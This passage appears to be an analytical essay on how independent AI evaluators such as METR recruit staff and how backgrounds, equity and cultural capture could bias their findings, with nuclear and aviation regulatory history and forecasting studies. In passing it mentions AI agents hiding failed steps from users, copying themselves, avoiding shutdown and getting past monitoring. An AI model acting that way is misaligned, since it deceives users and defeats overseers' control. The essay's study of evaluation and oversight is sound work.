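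The claim that only the companies can provide frontier experience is strongest for training, because no university or nonprofit trains models on the same scale. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) wrote that most researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. Her article is an opinion piece, and the first claim is true almost by definition if "capable" means having trained a frontier model. The private sector also includes banks, chipmakers and small software firms, so the share of new PhDs who go to the handful of frontier companies must be lower. The remaining 30% or so would be more than enough to staff an organisation of 35 people, if enough of them wanted the job.

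The claim is much weaker for testing. METR runs its evaluations on Inspect, a free set of tools from the UK AI Security Institute, along with its own software. A student can learn much of the routine by using Inspect on a model that anyone can download, and Parikh came to evaluation work from a payments company. People who join an evaluator get experience that few company engineers have, because they test models from several competing developers. Saunders and Ziegler moved from METR to Anthropic, which suggests that AI companies value what people learn at an evaluator.

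Embedded evaluation weakens the claim further. Someone who spends four months inside OpenAI looking at training records gets much of the experience that used to require a job there, while Apollo or METR pays her salary. Her employer can also decide how long she stays and whom to send next, but it has no say in how long a recruit worked at OpenAI before applying.

Even if nobody could learn these skills outside the companies, an evaluator would need only some of its staff to have worked there. In a team of six assessing OpenAI's training, two people with experience of training large models might be enough to recognise anything unusual, while the others designed tests, checked the statistics and examined whether the evidence supported the company's claim. METR seems to work somewhat like this already, since only two of the nine technical staff with known backgrounds came directly from AI companies.

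### Training programmes and unused applicants

The field clearly trains some of its own people, though the remaining step in the argument is that it can't. In MATS, established researchers supervise newcomers on a project for about three months. ARENA, a course in London lasting about a month, teaches the engineering behind language models and includes material on building evaluations. METR also develops its own people, for instance by hiring some of its contractors full-time.

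People who hire for AI safety organisations describe getting hundreds of applications for a single post, and some say that many of the applicants look well qualified. Yet posts can stay empty for months. Experienced professionals from government, law, healthcare and technology describe long efforts to get in, with lengthy tests and little explanation when they fail, and they doubt that organisations complaining of a shortage are looking very hard.

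These accounts don't necessarily contradict Barnes, because a field can have too many applicants and still have too few who are ready to work unsupervised. Many of the disappointed applicants are managers, communicators or policy specialists, whereas METR is mainly short of technical researchers. METR is advertising for people who can lead large projects from the first idea to delivery, which a three-month programme can't prepare a graduate to do. A small organisation also can't take on many beginners at once, because its senior researchers would have to stop evaluating models to supervise them. Irwin warns that training auditors may take longer than many people realise.

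Part of the shortage, however, comes from how organisations choose candidates. Hiring managers in AI safety admit that they find it hard to judge credentials from other fields, and some ask questions that test familiarity with the AI safety community more than ability. They may therefore reject an aviation investigator with 20 years of experience in reconstructing failures from incomplete records because she hasn't attended the field's conferences and doesn't know its vocabulary.

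We can't tell how large this part is from either side's complaints. Rejected applicants tend to overrate themselves, and employers see only the people they hired. An evaluator could learn more by giving a work test to a sample of applicants it would normally reject on their CVs, and having markers score it without knowing anyone's background. If these applicants did badly, the shortage would be much as METR describes it. METR already pays candidates to take such tests, so the trial would mainly require the markers' time.

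Location and pay matter too. METR strongly prefers people who can work in Berkeley, though it can usually sponsor visas. A mid-career statistician in Manchester or Nairobi might do excellent work on its trials but not want to move her family to California. METR may have good reasons for wanting its staff to work together in person, especially when they handle secrets, but this preference gives an advantage to people who already live near San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

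### How nuclear regulation found its experts

Older fields faced the same problem of finding judges for a technology that few people understood. Nuclear power in the United States began as a government secret, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the technology. A new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the wartime bomb programme at the start of 1947. That year it sought advice on the safety of its reactors, largely from people who had worked on the bomb. The physicist Edward Teller chaired its Reactor Safeguard Committee. Another member, John Wheeler, had worked on the reactors that made plutonium during the war. But the committee also included Abel Wolman, a sanitary engineer at Johns Hopkins University who was known for his work on water supply.

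Private companies could not own reactors until a second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, which left the AEC to both promote and regulate the new industry. By then the government was already training reactor experts. The AEC had opened a school of reactor technology at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1950, whose students included engineers from industry, and the navy was training crews for its first nuclear submarine. Much of the early expertise therefore passed from the state to the companies, the reverse of what happens in AI. A regulator could hire someone who had run a reactor at sea and had never worked for a power company.

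Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 to separate regulation from promotion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened the following January with the AEC's regulatory staff. Bigger changes came after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979. John Kemeny, a mathematician, chaired President Carter's commission of inquiry, whose members included a sociologist and a woman who lived near the plant. The commission concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people rather than equipment, and it criticised operators' training and the NRC's attitudes.

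The NRC responded partly by developing expertise that reactor builders had neglected, such as human factors, the study of how people and machines work together. It trains staff at its own centre in Chattanooga, Tennessee, which has simulated control rooms. It also stations resident inspectors at the plants, where they learn how a reactor runs day to day while working for the government. The NRC still hires from industry and gets much of its data from the companies it regulates, but it can now train newcomers itself.

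The comparison with AI is only partly encouraging. The NRC's independence in staffing depended on the navy and the national laboratories, which gave people experience of reactors outside the power industry, but no government appears to train frontier AI models. Reactors also changed slowly, so a course on a common design stayed useful for decades, whereas an evaluator's course on language models might need rewriting every few months. However, AI evaluators could recruit human factors specialists now, while the NRC took human factors seriously only after a serious accident.

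### How aircraft certification came to rely on manufacturers

In aviation, by contrast, as the regulator aged, it came to depend more on the industry. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 put the US Department of Commerce in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. William MacCracken, a lawyer who had been an army flying instructor, headed the department's new Aeronautics Branch. It needed inspectors who could tell a safe aeroplane from a dangerous one, which at the time meant experienced flyers and mechanics. Many had learned their trade in the army or the postal service, and government researchers had been studying flight since the 1910s, so here too the first experts did not all have to come from manufacturers.

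As aircraft grew more complicated, the government began in the 1940s to authorise private engineers, including employees of manufacturers, to approve some technical work on its behalf. An engineer paid by Boeing or Douglas might check a wing calculation as the government's representative. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inherited this system, expanded it in 2005 by allowing approved manufacturers to run certification units and select the employees who worked in them.

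This makes the regulator much more dependent on industry than hiring former employees does. A former Boeing employee at the FAA works only for the FAA, whereas a delegated engineer has to satisfy both the company that pays her and the regulator she represents. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Congress partly reversed the change. A December 2020 law required the FAA to approve the people manufacturers select for these units, and authorised money for the agency to recruit technical specialists.

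Congress did not end delegation, largely because of the cost. Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's system, so he had no reason to give a low figure, but he was right that the problem was money. Universities had taught aeronautical engineering for generations, and the United States relied on manufacturers' staff because it had decided not to pay for enough of its own.

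### Necessary at first, optional later

Some dependence was unavoidable at first in both industries, because only a new technology's makers and first users have handled it. METR was in a similar position in 2022. Few people had tried to measure whether a language model could act autonomously, and excluding everyone from OpenAI would have meant excluding METR's founder, who had worked there.

Four years later, an evaluator can staff most of the work without hiring from AI companies. It can find cloud engineers, statisticians, security specialists and economists elsewhere. It can teach elicitation to capable programmers, and its own staff can supervise them. It still can't easily produce someone who has trained a frontier model and knows from experience when a company's account of that training leaves something out. For a few posts, hiring from the companies may remain necessary as long as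 only companies build these models.

Legislators also affect how quickly this dependence can fall. If Massachusetts immediately required frequent risk assessments, auditors would have to hire people who are already trained, most of whom work at the companies. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is working on a federal bill with Don Beyer, told Irwin's publication, Transformer, that the bill would phase in independent auditors and have the government do some of the work in the meantime. That would give auditors time to train people, if the government could find enough evaluators of its own.

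Evaluators that trained their own staff would then have to keep them. An evaluator that spends two years teaching a statistician to test AI agents makes her much more valuable to Anthropic, which can offer her shares. The NRC's inspectors can leave for power companies too, but those companies don't usually make their engineers rich. Evaluators could raise pay, now that METR at least has the money, or train more people than they need because some will leave. Either would cost more than hiring an engineer whom OpenAI has already trained.

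## How recruitment could bias their conclusions

An AI agent in a test might open a file outside the folder named in its instructions. One evaluator might write that the agent ignored its limits, while another writes that the instructions were vague and the agent was looking for something it needed. Both descriptions fit the transcript. A team will make AI look more dangerous than it is if it habitually prefers the first description, or excuse the company that trained the agent if it habitually prefers the second.

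Staff backgrounds could bias a team's conclusions in either direction, so calling an evaluator "biased" means little without saying which direction. The same person can also be biased in opposite directions about AI's danger in general and about one company's conduct, so it helps to consider these judgements separately. A former Anthropic engineer might exaggerate the chance that AI escapes human control and also think too well of how her old colleagues are handling that risk.

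Recruitment could distort findings in at least five ways. The directions in the table are expectations based on the reasoning below, not measurements.

| Mechanism | Effect on judgements of AI's danger | Effect on judgements of a company |
|---|---|---|
| Self-selection by belief | Exaggerates it | Unclear, perhaps harsher on all of them |
| Shared training | Either direction | Either direction |
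| Retained equity | Can exaggerate what a model can do | Softer on that company, perhaps harsher on rivals |
| Friendship and cultural capture | Depends on whose outlook staff adopt | Softer on companies where friends work |
| Prospect of a company job | Probably small | Softer on likely employers |

### Self-selection by belief

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that an organisation's behaviour depends mainly on the kind of people in it. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, summarise the three stages of his model as attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to organisations whose members resemble them, the organisations choose applicants who resemble their existing staff, and those who don't fit in leave. The staff become more alike over time even if nobody intends it.

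Attraction produces the early-adopter problem at an evaluator because people who doubt that AI is dangerous rarely apply. If a doubter does apply, her interviewers may find her less motivated than a candidate who has worried about loss of control for years. If she is hired and still thinks her colleagues are worrying about nothing, she'll probably look for another job.

A calculation shows how strong the effect could be. All the figures are assumptions. Suppose there are 1,000 qualified researchers, of whom 200 (20%) believe that loss of control is a serious risk, and that believers are ten times as likely to apply to an evaluator:

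1. Half of the 200 believers apply, which makes 100 applicants.
2. Only 5% of the 800 others apply, which makes 40. Believers are now 100 of 140 applicants, or about 71%.
3. The evaluator hires one in five of the believers and one in ten of the others, a two-to-one preference. It takes on 20 believers and 4 others, so believers are about 83% of the new staff.
4. If half of the others later leave and all the believers stay, the share rises to about 91%.

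In a team of 35, 83% would be 29 people, whereas a random draw from the qualified researchers would contain about seven believers.

Most of this shift happens before the evaluator makes any decision. If it hired without any preference, believers would still be 71% of the staff. To reduce that to half through hiring decisions alone, it would have to favour doubters by two and a half to one, which would be hard to defend to the candidates it rejected. But if believers were only twice as likely as doubters to apply, a third of the staff would be believers under even-handed hiring. An evaluator worried about this mechanism should therefore pay more attention to who applies than to its interviews.

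The 20% could be far off, because the number of believers depends on how the question is asked. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the researchers surveyed were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence. If the figure were 3%, believers would make up about 38% of the staff after hiring. But 3% is probably too low here, since someone can consider a risk serious and still worry more about something else.

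Evidence for Schneider's general model is mixed. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998) compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities. That fits the model but doesn't show which stage made them similar, and managers may also grow alike by working together.

*Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988) tested only the first stage, attraction. The researchers measured 14 psychological needs in students close to graduation, then showed them taped interviews with two invented employers. One employer rewarded individual performance and the other collective effort, and each student had to accept a job offer from one of them. The students who chose the first employer differed from those who chose the second in their need for achievement, but in none of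 the other 13 needs. This is weak support for the idea that organisations attract a particular type of person.

Attraction is probably stronger at AI evaluators than in that experiment. The invented employers differed in how they rewarded people, whereas METR and Apollo differ from most technology employers in what they believe about the future. Someone can take a job despite disliking its bonus scheme, but would find it harder to spend years preparing for a danger they don't believe in. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with AI safety experts, acknowledges a similar selection bias, because the interviewer approached only people who already accepted to some degree that AI could threaten humanity's existence. It also lacks anyone from MIRI, which several interviewees criticised, so even a sample of believers can leave out part of the range of views among them.

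If the shared belief is wrong or too strong, this mechanism leads the organisations to exaggerate the danger. Its effect on how they judge companies is less clear, because a believer may distrust everyone who builds advanced AI or may favour the company that talks about the danger most.

### Shared training and blind spots

People who disagree about the danger can still make the same mistakes if they learned the same methods. Bretz and colleagues pointed out that employers who keep recruiting from the same universities and using the same selection tests get a narrower range of people. For AI evaluators, the equivalents are programmes such as MATS and ARENA, a few research groups, and the safety teams of a few companies.

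The resulting errors could understate or overstate the danger. A team trained on ARC Evals' tests of a single agent copying itself might pay too little attention to agents that cooperate, as in the Hugging Face attack. A team trained on examples of scheming might interpret a clumsy mistake as deception. Former company engineers might all assume that a safeguard works because every company they know uses it.

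A formula from statistics shows what shared errors cost. Suppose each member of a team estimates the chance that a model could get round its safeguards, and the team takes the average. If the members' errors are unrelated, the errors partly cancel out, and the average gets more reliable with each person added. If the errors are related, they cancel out less. For n people whose errors have a correlation of r with one another, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the effective sample size is:

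n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the number of independent people whose average would be equally reliable. It follows from the variance of an average, which measures how much the average would vary if one could repeat the exercise. With independent errors, the variance is one person's variance divided by n. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (n − 1)r, so the team's average is as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people.

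For a team of 35 people, roughly METR's size in the summer of 2026, and an assumed correlation of r = 0.3, the formula gives 35 / (1 + 34 × 0.3) = 35 / 11.2 ≈ 3.1. The team therefore provides about as much independent information as three people. The table shows the results for other assumed correlations and for a team ten times as large.

| Correlation of errors (assumed) | Effective size of 35 people | Effective size of 350 people |
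|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 350 |
| 0.05 | 13.0 | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, hiring 315 more people of the same kind adds almost nothing to the team's effective size, which can never exceed 1/r. Lowering the correlation to 0.1 without hiring anyone more than doubles the effective size. The much larger team that Barnes would like could run many more tests, but its members' agreement would not be much better evidence unless they came from more varied places.

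Nobody appears to have measured r for any evaluator. The formula also applies only to judgements that a team pools, such as how strongly to word a warning. It is of little use for a time horizon, which depends more on the tasks and the human testers than on how many colleagues agree with the result.

The available reading adds to the problem. People who find a danger convincing may spend their careers developing the case for it, while people who don't usually work on something else. A newcomer to AI safety will therefore meet many detailed arguments that the risk is high and fewer equally detailed replies. She can correct for this by reading AI risk's public critics, who have been writing for decades and don't take long to find. But she has to want to look, and a three-month programme built around a research project leaves little time for it.

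Varied recruitment also has drawbacks. Jackson and Chung report that workplace research links diversity with more conflict, weaker cohesion and higher turnover, as well as with more innovation and better strategic decisions. An evaluator with three weeks to test a model may reasonably want people who already understand one another. Jackson and Chung also warn that visible traits such as age and ethnicity are only weakly related to psychological ones. A team could therefore vary in age, ethnicity and degree subject even if all its members came to AI through the same few essays.

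### Retained equity

Someone who leaves an AI company may keep shares in it. If an evaluator still owned $2 million of OpenAI stock, and her critical report would delay a model and lower the company's value by 1%, publishing it would cost her $20,000. The same shares could make her too critical of Anthropic or Google DeepMind, since a rival's setback may help OpenAI.

Equity may lead people to play down danger or to exaggerate it, depending on the finding. A report that a model can work alone for several days makes it look more dangerous but also more valuable. A report that the company's monitoring doesn't work mainly suggests delay and expense. A shareholder therefore has a reason to overstate what the model can do and understate what is wrong with the safeguards. Some outsiders already suspect that AI companies talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful.

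Getting rid of a stake in a private company isn't always simple, because employees generally can't sell shares whenever they like and may have to wait for a sale that the company arranges. Some give shares away instead. Anthropic has encouraged this by matching donations of equity, and its early employees got the most generous terms. Someone who has promised her shares to a charity has given up the personal gain, but she still has part of the conflict of interest because she wants the price to rise so that the charity gets more.

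Even people who hold equity disagree about how much it sways people. One Anthropic employee argued in an online discussion that shares had a tiny effect on their own judgement, and that living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably shaped people's views on these questions at least ten times as much. Others replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. That is true, so a shareholder's assurance doesn't settle the matter. But the employee could still be right about the relative sizes, in which case an evaluator that made every recruit sell their shares would remove the bias that is easiest to measure and leave a larger one.

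### Friendship and cultural capture

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) tried to explain why American financial regulators had so often sided with the banks before the crisis of 2007–2009. Bribery and self-interest didn't seem sufficient, because many officials sincerely believed that freer markets were good for the public. Kwak called the missing influence cultural capture. An overseer comes to share the industry's outlook, without being paid to, through three channels: common background, status and social ties.

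Shared identity can bias people's judgment because they trust those they see as belonging to their own group. Kwak describes a 2010 visit to a large financial institution by people setting up a new consumer protection agency. A company executive mistook an employee of a bank regulator for one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the employee answered, and then named the regulator. Large banks usually have a team of regulators working on their premises, which may be why this one felt closer to the bank than to the visitors from Washington.

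Status matters too, because people defer to those with prestige even on subjects where the prestige is irrelevant. Kwak gives the example of a society where people listen more to great turtle hunters than to others on public affairs. In AI, researchers at the leading companies have the money, the newest models and knowledge that nobody outside has. An evaluator may give these researchers' opinions on whether a safeguard is adequate more weight than their arguments deserve.

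Relationships could also bias their conclusions, because people find it harder to act against someone whose good opinion they want, particularly if that person is watching and they will meet again. Kwak cites a study of supermarket cashiers, whose speed depended on how fast the colleagues who could see them from behind worked. The effect disappeared when their shifts rarely overlapped. Embedded evaluators meet both conditions, since they work every day in view of the engineers they assess.

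A shared past at a company can strengthen all three channels. An employee of the agency that oversaw offshore drilling said that almost all the inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had worked for oil companies on the same platforms they inspected, and that some had childhood friends there. Someone who has moved from Google DeepMind to METR may have similar ties to the people who train Google's models. But people in the AI safety community also form such ties without having worked at a company. An evaluator who knew several Anthropic researchers from a student group might go easier on Anthropic than on a company whose staff she had never met.

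Kwak expected cultural capture to matter most where questions are complex and an agency has little capacity to study them, since people who can't settle an argument on its merits tend to side with those they trust. AI evaluation is often like this, especially when a few outsiders have to check a company's claims about its training.

But identity can also make overseers stricter. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which tends to attract people who want to protect the environment from industry. METR may resemble that agency more than a bank regulator, because many of its staff chose the work out of concern about AI. They may therefore identify more with the companies' safety teams, who share that concern, than with the companies as a whole. If so, METR would probably be tough on a decision to release a model early but lenient about a flawed safety test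 designed by a friend.

Cultural capture is hard to prove. An official who agrees with a bank may have given in to social pressure or may find its argument better, and her decision looks the same either way. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, conceded this, remarking that it was hard to find data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children. So critics can accuse any evaluator of cultural capture, and the evaluator can hardly ever show that they're wrong. Kwak still thought the idea worth keeping, because rules that cover only money protect an agency from bribery but not from other kinds of influence.

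### The prospect of a future company job

An evaluator who has never worked at an AI company may hope to do so, which could make her reluctant to embarrass a likely employer. Ziegler and Saunders moved from METR to Anthropic, though nothing suggests that the prospect of moving affected the work of either. Similar moves were common in finance. Kwak reports that 148 former employees of financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010.

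In Hashim's newsletter issue listing the companies' recent hires, Celia Ford argued that experts' incentives may change once they merely think they have a good chance of a company job. The financial incentive is strong for academics. Ford put median American salaries for professors of philosophy, political science and economics at between $80,000 and $124,000, and said that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earned nearly three times as much. The pay gap between METR's researchers and company staff is mostly in equity.

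Wanting a job at an AI company can make evaluators more thorough rather than more lenient, because the company may want to hire whoever found the worst flaw in its last model. This incentive is stronger for work that shows measurable skill, such as breaking a monitoring system, than for public criticism of the company's leaders, which shows no special skill and may annoy the person who approves the hire. An evaluator who wants a company job might therefore do excellent technical work but write a timid summary.

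Her present job may bias her in the opposite direction. Donors support METR because they think AI could be very dangerous, and they would have less reason to give if it repeatedly found that loss of control was far-fetched. METR's salaries are now close to the companies', which weakens the reply people in AI safety sometimes give, that nobody goes into the field to get rich. This pressure applies to everyone on the staff, including an air accident investigator who had no opinion about AI before METR hired her.

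### Does a belief's origin make it false?

People's backgrounds may explain their beliefs, but that isn't a good reason to disregard those beliefs. This applies both to evaluators' staff who came from the AI safety community and believe AI is dangerous, and to former company staff who think a safeguard is adequate.

Philosophers have examined accusations of the form "you just believe that because...". *You just believe that because* (White, 2010) begins with a harmless case. White believes that his friend Tom's new baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory caused the belief, but it is also a good reason for it, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Whether explaining where a belief came from discredits it therefore depends on whether the cause is also a reason.

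Other causes are more troubling. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that most people who studied at Oxford when he did accepted a certain distinction in the philosophy of language, while most of those who studied at Harvard rejected it. He suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. Where someone studied has no bearing on whether the distinction is sound. Someone who joined an AI safety group in her first week at university, and might as easily have joined the chess club, is in a similar position.

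Even then the belief may be true, and she may since have found good reasons for it. Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* that learning about such an influence undermines a belief only in some cases. One way to identify those cases is to ask whether the influence would have produced the belief even if it were false. A student group that recruits by temperament would have worried members whether or not AI was dangerous, but three years of testing models with good tests would not have made someone worried if AI were safe.

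Evaluators' staff could be unusually worried about AI because of selection by information or selection by attitude. Under selection by information, they joined because they had seen evidence that others hadn't, or had thought harder about the evidence. For example, few people outside the field had watched a model try to copy itself to another server, and those who had may have been right to change careers. Under selection by attitude, they joined because of their temperament or their friends, and would have been just as worried about a harmless technology.

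In the hiring calculation, 29 of an evaluator's 35 staff consider loss of control a serious risk. If 20% of the qualified researchers in the original pool held that belief, and attitude accounted for all the sorting after that, the staff majority would add no evidence for the belief beyond the 20% we already knew about, though the belief could still be correct.

A few observations would help to tell the two kinds of selection apart:

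- Give competent outsiders the evidence that convinced the staff. If information explains the difference, the two groups should move closer together. If they read the same material carefully and stay as far apart as before, attitude probably explains more.
- Compare forecasts. Better-informed people should do better on questions with a clear answer and a deadline, including those where the right answer turns out to be that nothing bad happened. People who are only more worried will do well when things go wrong and badly when they don't.
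- Look for changes of mind in both directions. Someone who follows the evidence should become less worried after a reassuring result, at least occasionally.
- Ask when people became convinced and what convinced them. A date soon after a striking experiment points to information. But this is the weakest of the four, because people tidy up their memories and because someone persuaded early by a good argument deserves credit for it.

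Technical training alone doesn't seem to produce agreement. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate-level courses or professional experience in machine learning. They fell into two camps, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The split doesn't show which camp has selected its members badly, because it could reflect different evidence or different temperaments.

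A neutral group to compare with evaluators' staff is hard to find. Even general forecasters, who predict elections and wars as well as technology, may be a biased sample, because those who came to think that AI would probably cause a catastrophe might well have left to work on AI safety. The remaining forecasters would then be disproportionately people who found the danger unconvincing, and their lower estimates would partly reflect who had left.

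## What the evidence says about bias

A direct test of whether evaluators' backgrounds bias them would give the same material to people with different backgrounds and compare their conclusions. Two studies involving the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, come fairly close, although neither asked evaluators to read real test results. The other evidence is less direct and concerns how METR has handled surprising results, which people it chose to compare AI against, and what happened in older professions when overseers took jobs in the industry.

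### How a direct test would work

Suppose researchers collected 40 transcripts of AI agents at work and planted a fault in 20 of them, such as an agent hiding a failed step from its user. They could give all 40 to former engineers from frontier AI companies, to members of the AI safety community who had never worked at one, and to outsiders with similar technical skills. Each person would mark the transcripts that showed dangerous behaviour.

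The planted faults are necessary because disagreement alone doesn't show who is wrong. Here are invented results for two of the groups:

| Group | Faults found, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 20 clean transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Community members | 18 | 12 |
| Outsiders | 9 | 3 |

The community members found twice as many faults, but they also raised four times as many false alarms. Psychologists use a measure called d′ to separate a person's ability to tell two things apart from her readiness to raise the alarm:

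d′ = z(share of faults found) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the community members, d′ is z(0.90) − z(0.60) = 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. For the outsiders, it is z(0.45) − z(0.15) = −0.13 + 1.04 = 0.91. The two groups are almost equally good at telling faulty transcripts from clean ones. They differ mainly in how much evidence they need before calling something dangerous. An evaluator might reasonably prefer the lower threshold if a missed danger would be much worse than a false alarm, but its readers should know which threshold it uses.

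Researchers could run a second test for loyalty to a former employer. They would write a safety report for an imaginary model and put Anthropic's name on half the copies and a rival's name on the rest. If former Anthropic staff judged the report more mildly under Anthropic's name, the name would have to be the reason, since the copies would be otherwise identical.

The main obstacle is finding enough people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which most social scientists would call medium-sized, takes 16/0.25 = 64 people per group. Three groups would need 192 people, more than five times METR's staff, so several evaluators would have to take part. People who know that researchers are testing them for bias may also be more careful than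 usual.

### Forecasters who read the same arguments

In spring 2023, FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 in the concerned group were all experts on AI or its risks. The 11 sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. Over about eight weeks they read background material, argued with one another and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. FRI published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

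At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity could not recover) by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group's median had gone from 250 times the sceptics' to about 167 times. The debate may not have caused even this small change, because many participants did not credit its arguments for their changes.

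FRI's researchers looked into why the gap had stayed so wide. Neither a lack of effort nor a failure to understand the other side seemed to explain it, and different expectations for the years up to 2030 explained only a little. The two groups disagreed much more about what would happen later in the century and about how to judge such claims. Sceptics tended to think that large changes take longer than enthusiasts expect, and that an extraordinary claim like human extinction needs very strong evidence. The concerned group gave less weight to precedent, since nobody has lived alongside machines more capable than people. The groups were much closer on the risk of a broader set of severe harms over a thousand years, with medians of 40% and 30%.

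This result suggests that people's starting outlook matters more than their information, since two months with the same material barely brought the groups together. That applies to both the sceptics and the concerned, so it doesn't show which side's outlook is mistaken. The study was also small, and FRI picked the participants because they disagreed. They mostly exchanged arguments, and watching an AI agent attack a real company might have moved the sceptics more than reading an essay about the possibility.

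One of the most useful questions was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. FRI estimated that learning the answer would close about 5% of the gap between the two sides on average. So each side expected to give an evaluator's finding some weight, but only a limited amount. If the sceptics came to believe that METR hired only people who were already worried about AI, they would have a reason to give its findings less weight.

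FRI has also checked how earlier forecasts turned out. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. The superforecasters, who were generally less worried about AI than the experts, were further off on this question. But across the whole tournament, FRI found no clear relationship between how accurate people were on near-term questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

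The second study, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), is closer to what evaluators do. METR and FRI gave 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters several hypothetical test results. For one question, participants assumed that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and estimated the chance that AI progress would speed up to more than three times its recent pace.

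This design keeps the finding the same and changes only who interprets it. But an imagined result has no correct interpretation to score answers against. By the 16/d² rule, a study with only about nine people per group could reliably detect only a huge difference, of at least about 1.3 standard deviations. The experts and superforecasters also differed in both knowledge and outlook, so either could explain a gap between them.

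Members of the AI safety community don't all think alike. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them from 2023 and early 2024, including Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who is now at METR too. Seven largely accepted the usual story in which AI with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly disagreed with it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Their errors are therefore unlikely to be perfectly correlated, which affects how much their agreement is worth. However, some of them thought the community was too insular and lacked independent thought, a criticism that insiders have little reason to invent.

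### A slowdown that nobody predicted

METR's 2025 trial found evidence that AI programming tools slowed programmers down. This is the best example of a finding that METR's staff had little reason to want. METR worries that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's ability to keep up, and the finding made that worry look less urgent. METR published the result prominently and called it surprising.

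The trial covered 16 developers and 246 tasks, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI tools. The confidence interval for the 19% slowdown, meaning the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, METR also collected predictions from experts who would not take part. Machine learning experts expected tasks to take 38% less time with AI, and economics experts expected 39% less.

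The economists came from a different discipline but made almost exactly the same mistake, so an evaluator that had hired them for a fresh view of this question would have got the same wrong answer. The experiment corrected the error. Recruiting people from varied backgrounds may help an evaluator more in choosing which experiment to run than in predicting its result.

METR also ran an AI agent on a small set of the trial's tasks. In the summer of 2025, it told its donors that the agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. METR scores the tasks behind its time horizons automatically, so it was drawing attention to a weakness in its own best-known measurement.

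METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. This time, AI appeared to speed developers up instead of slowing them down. The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility of no effect.

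In February, METR (2026) described the data from its new trial as unreliable because of a selection effect. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

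An invented example shows why this hides part of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 5 hours each and doesn't help with the others, so it saves 25 of the 100 hours, or 25%. If she holds back three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only seven tasks, and AI saves 10 of their 70 hours, or about 14%. Her measurements are accurate, but the trial underestimates the saving by almost half.

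METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its estimate. One would expect that conclusion from an organisation worried about fast AI progress, so a critic might ask whether METR examined the first trial as hard as the second. But METR gave specific reasons, backed by what the developers told it, and published the data. It also warned that the trial was only very weak evidence of how much faster developers had become. If it had wanted to frighten people, it could have reported only the 18%.

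### The investigation of Anthropic

The November 2026 report on Anthropic is harder to interpret. METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research from 12 August to 29 October. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. An index of test scores, which was part of the evidence, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI but said that this figure was very uncertain.

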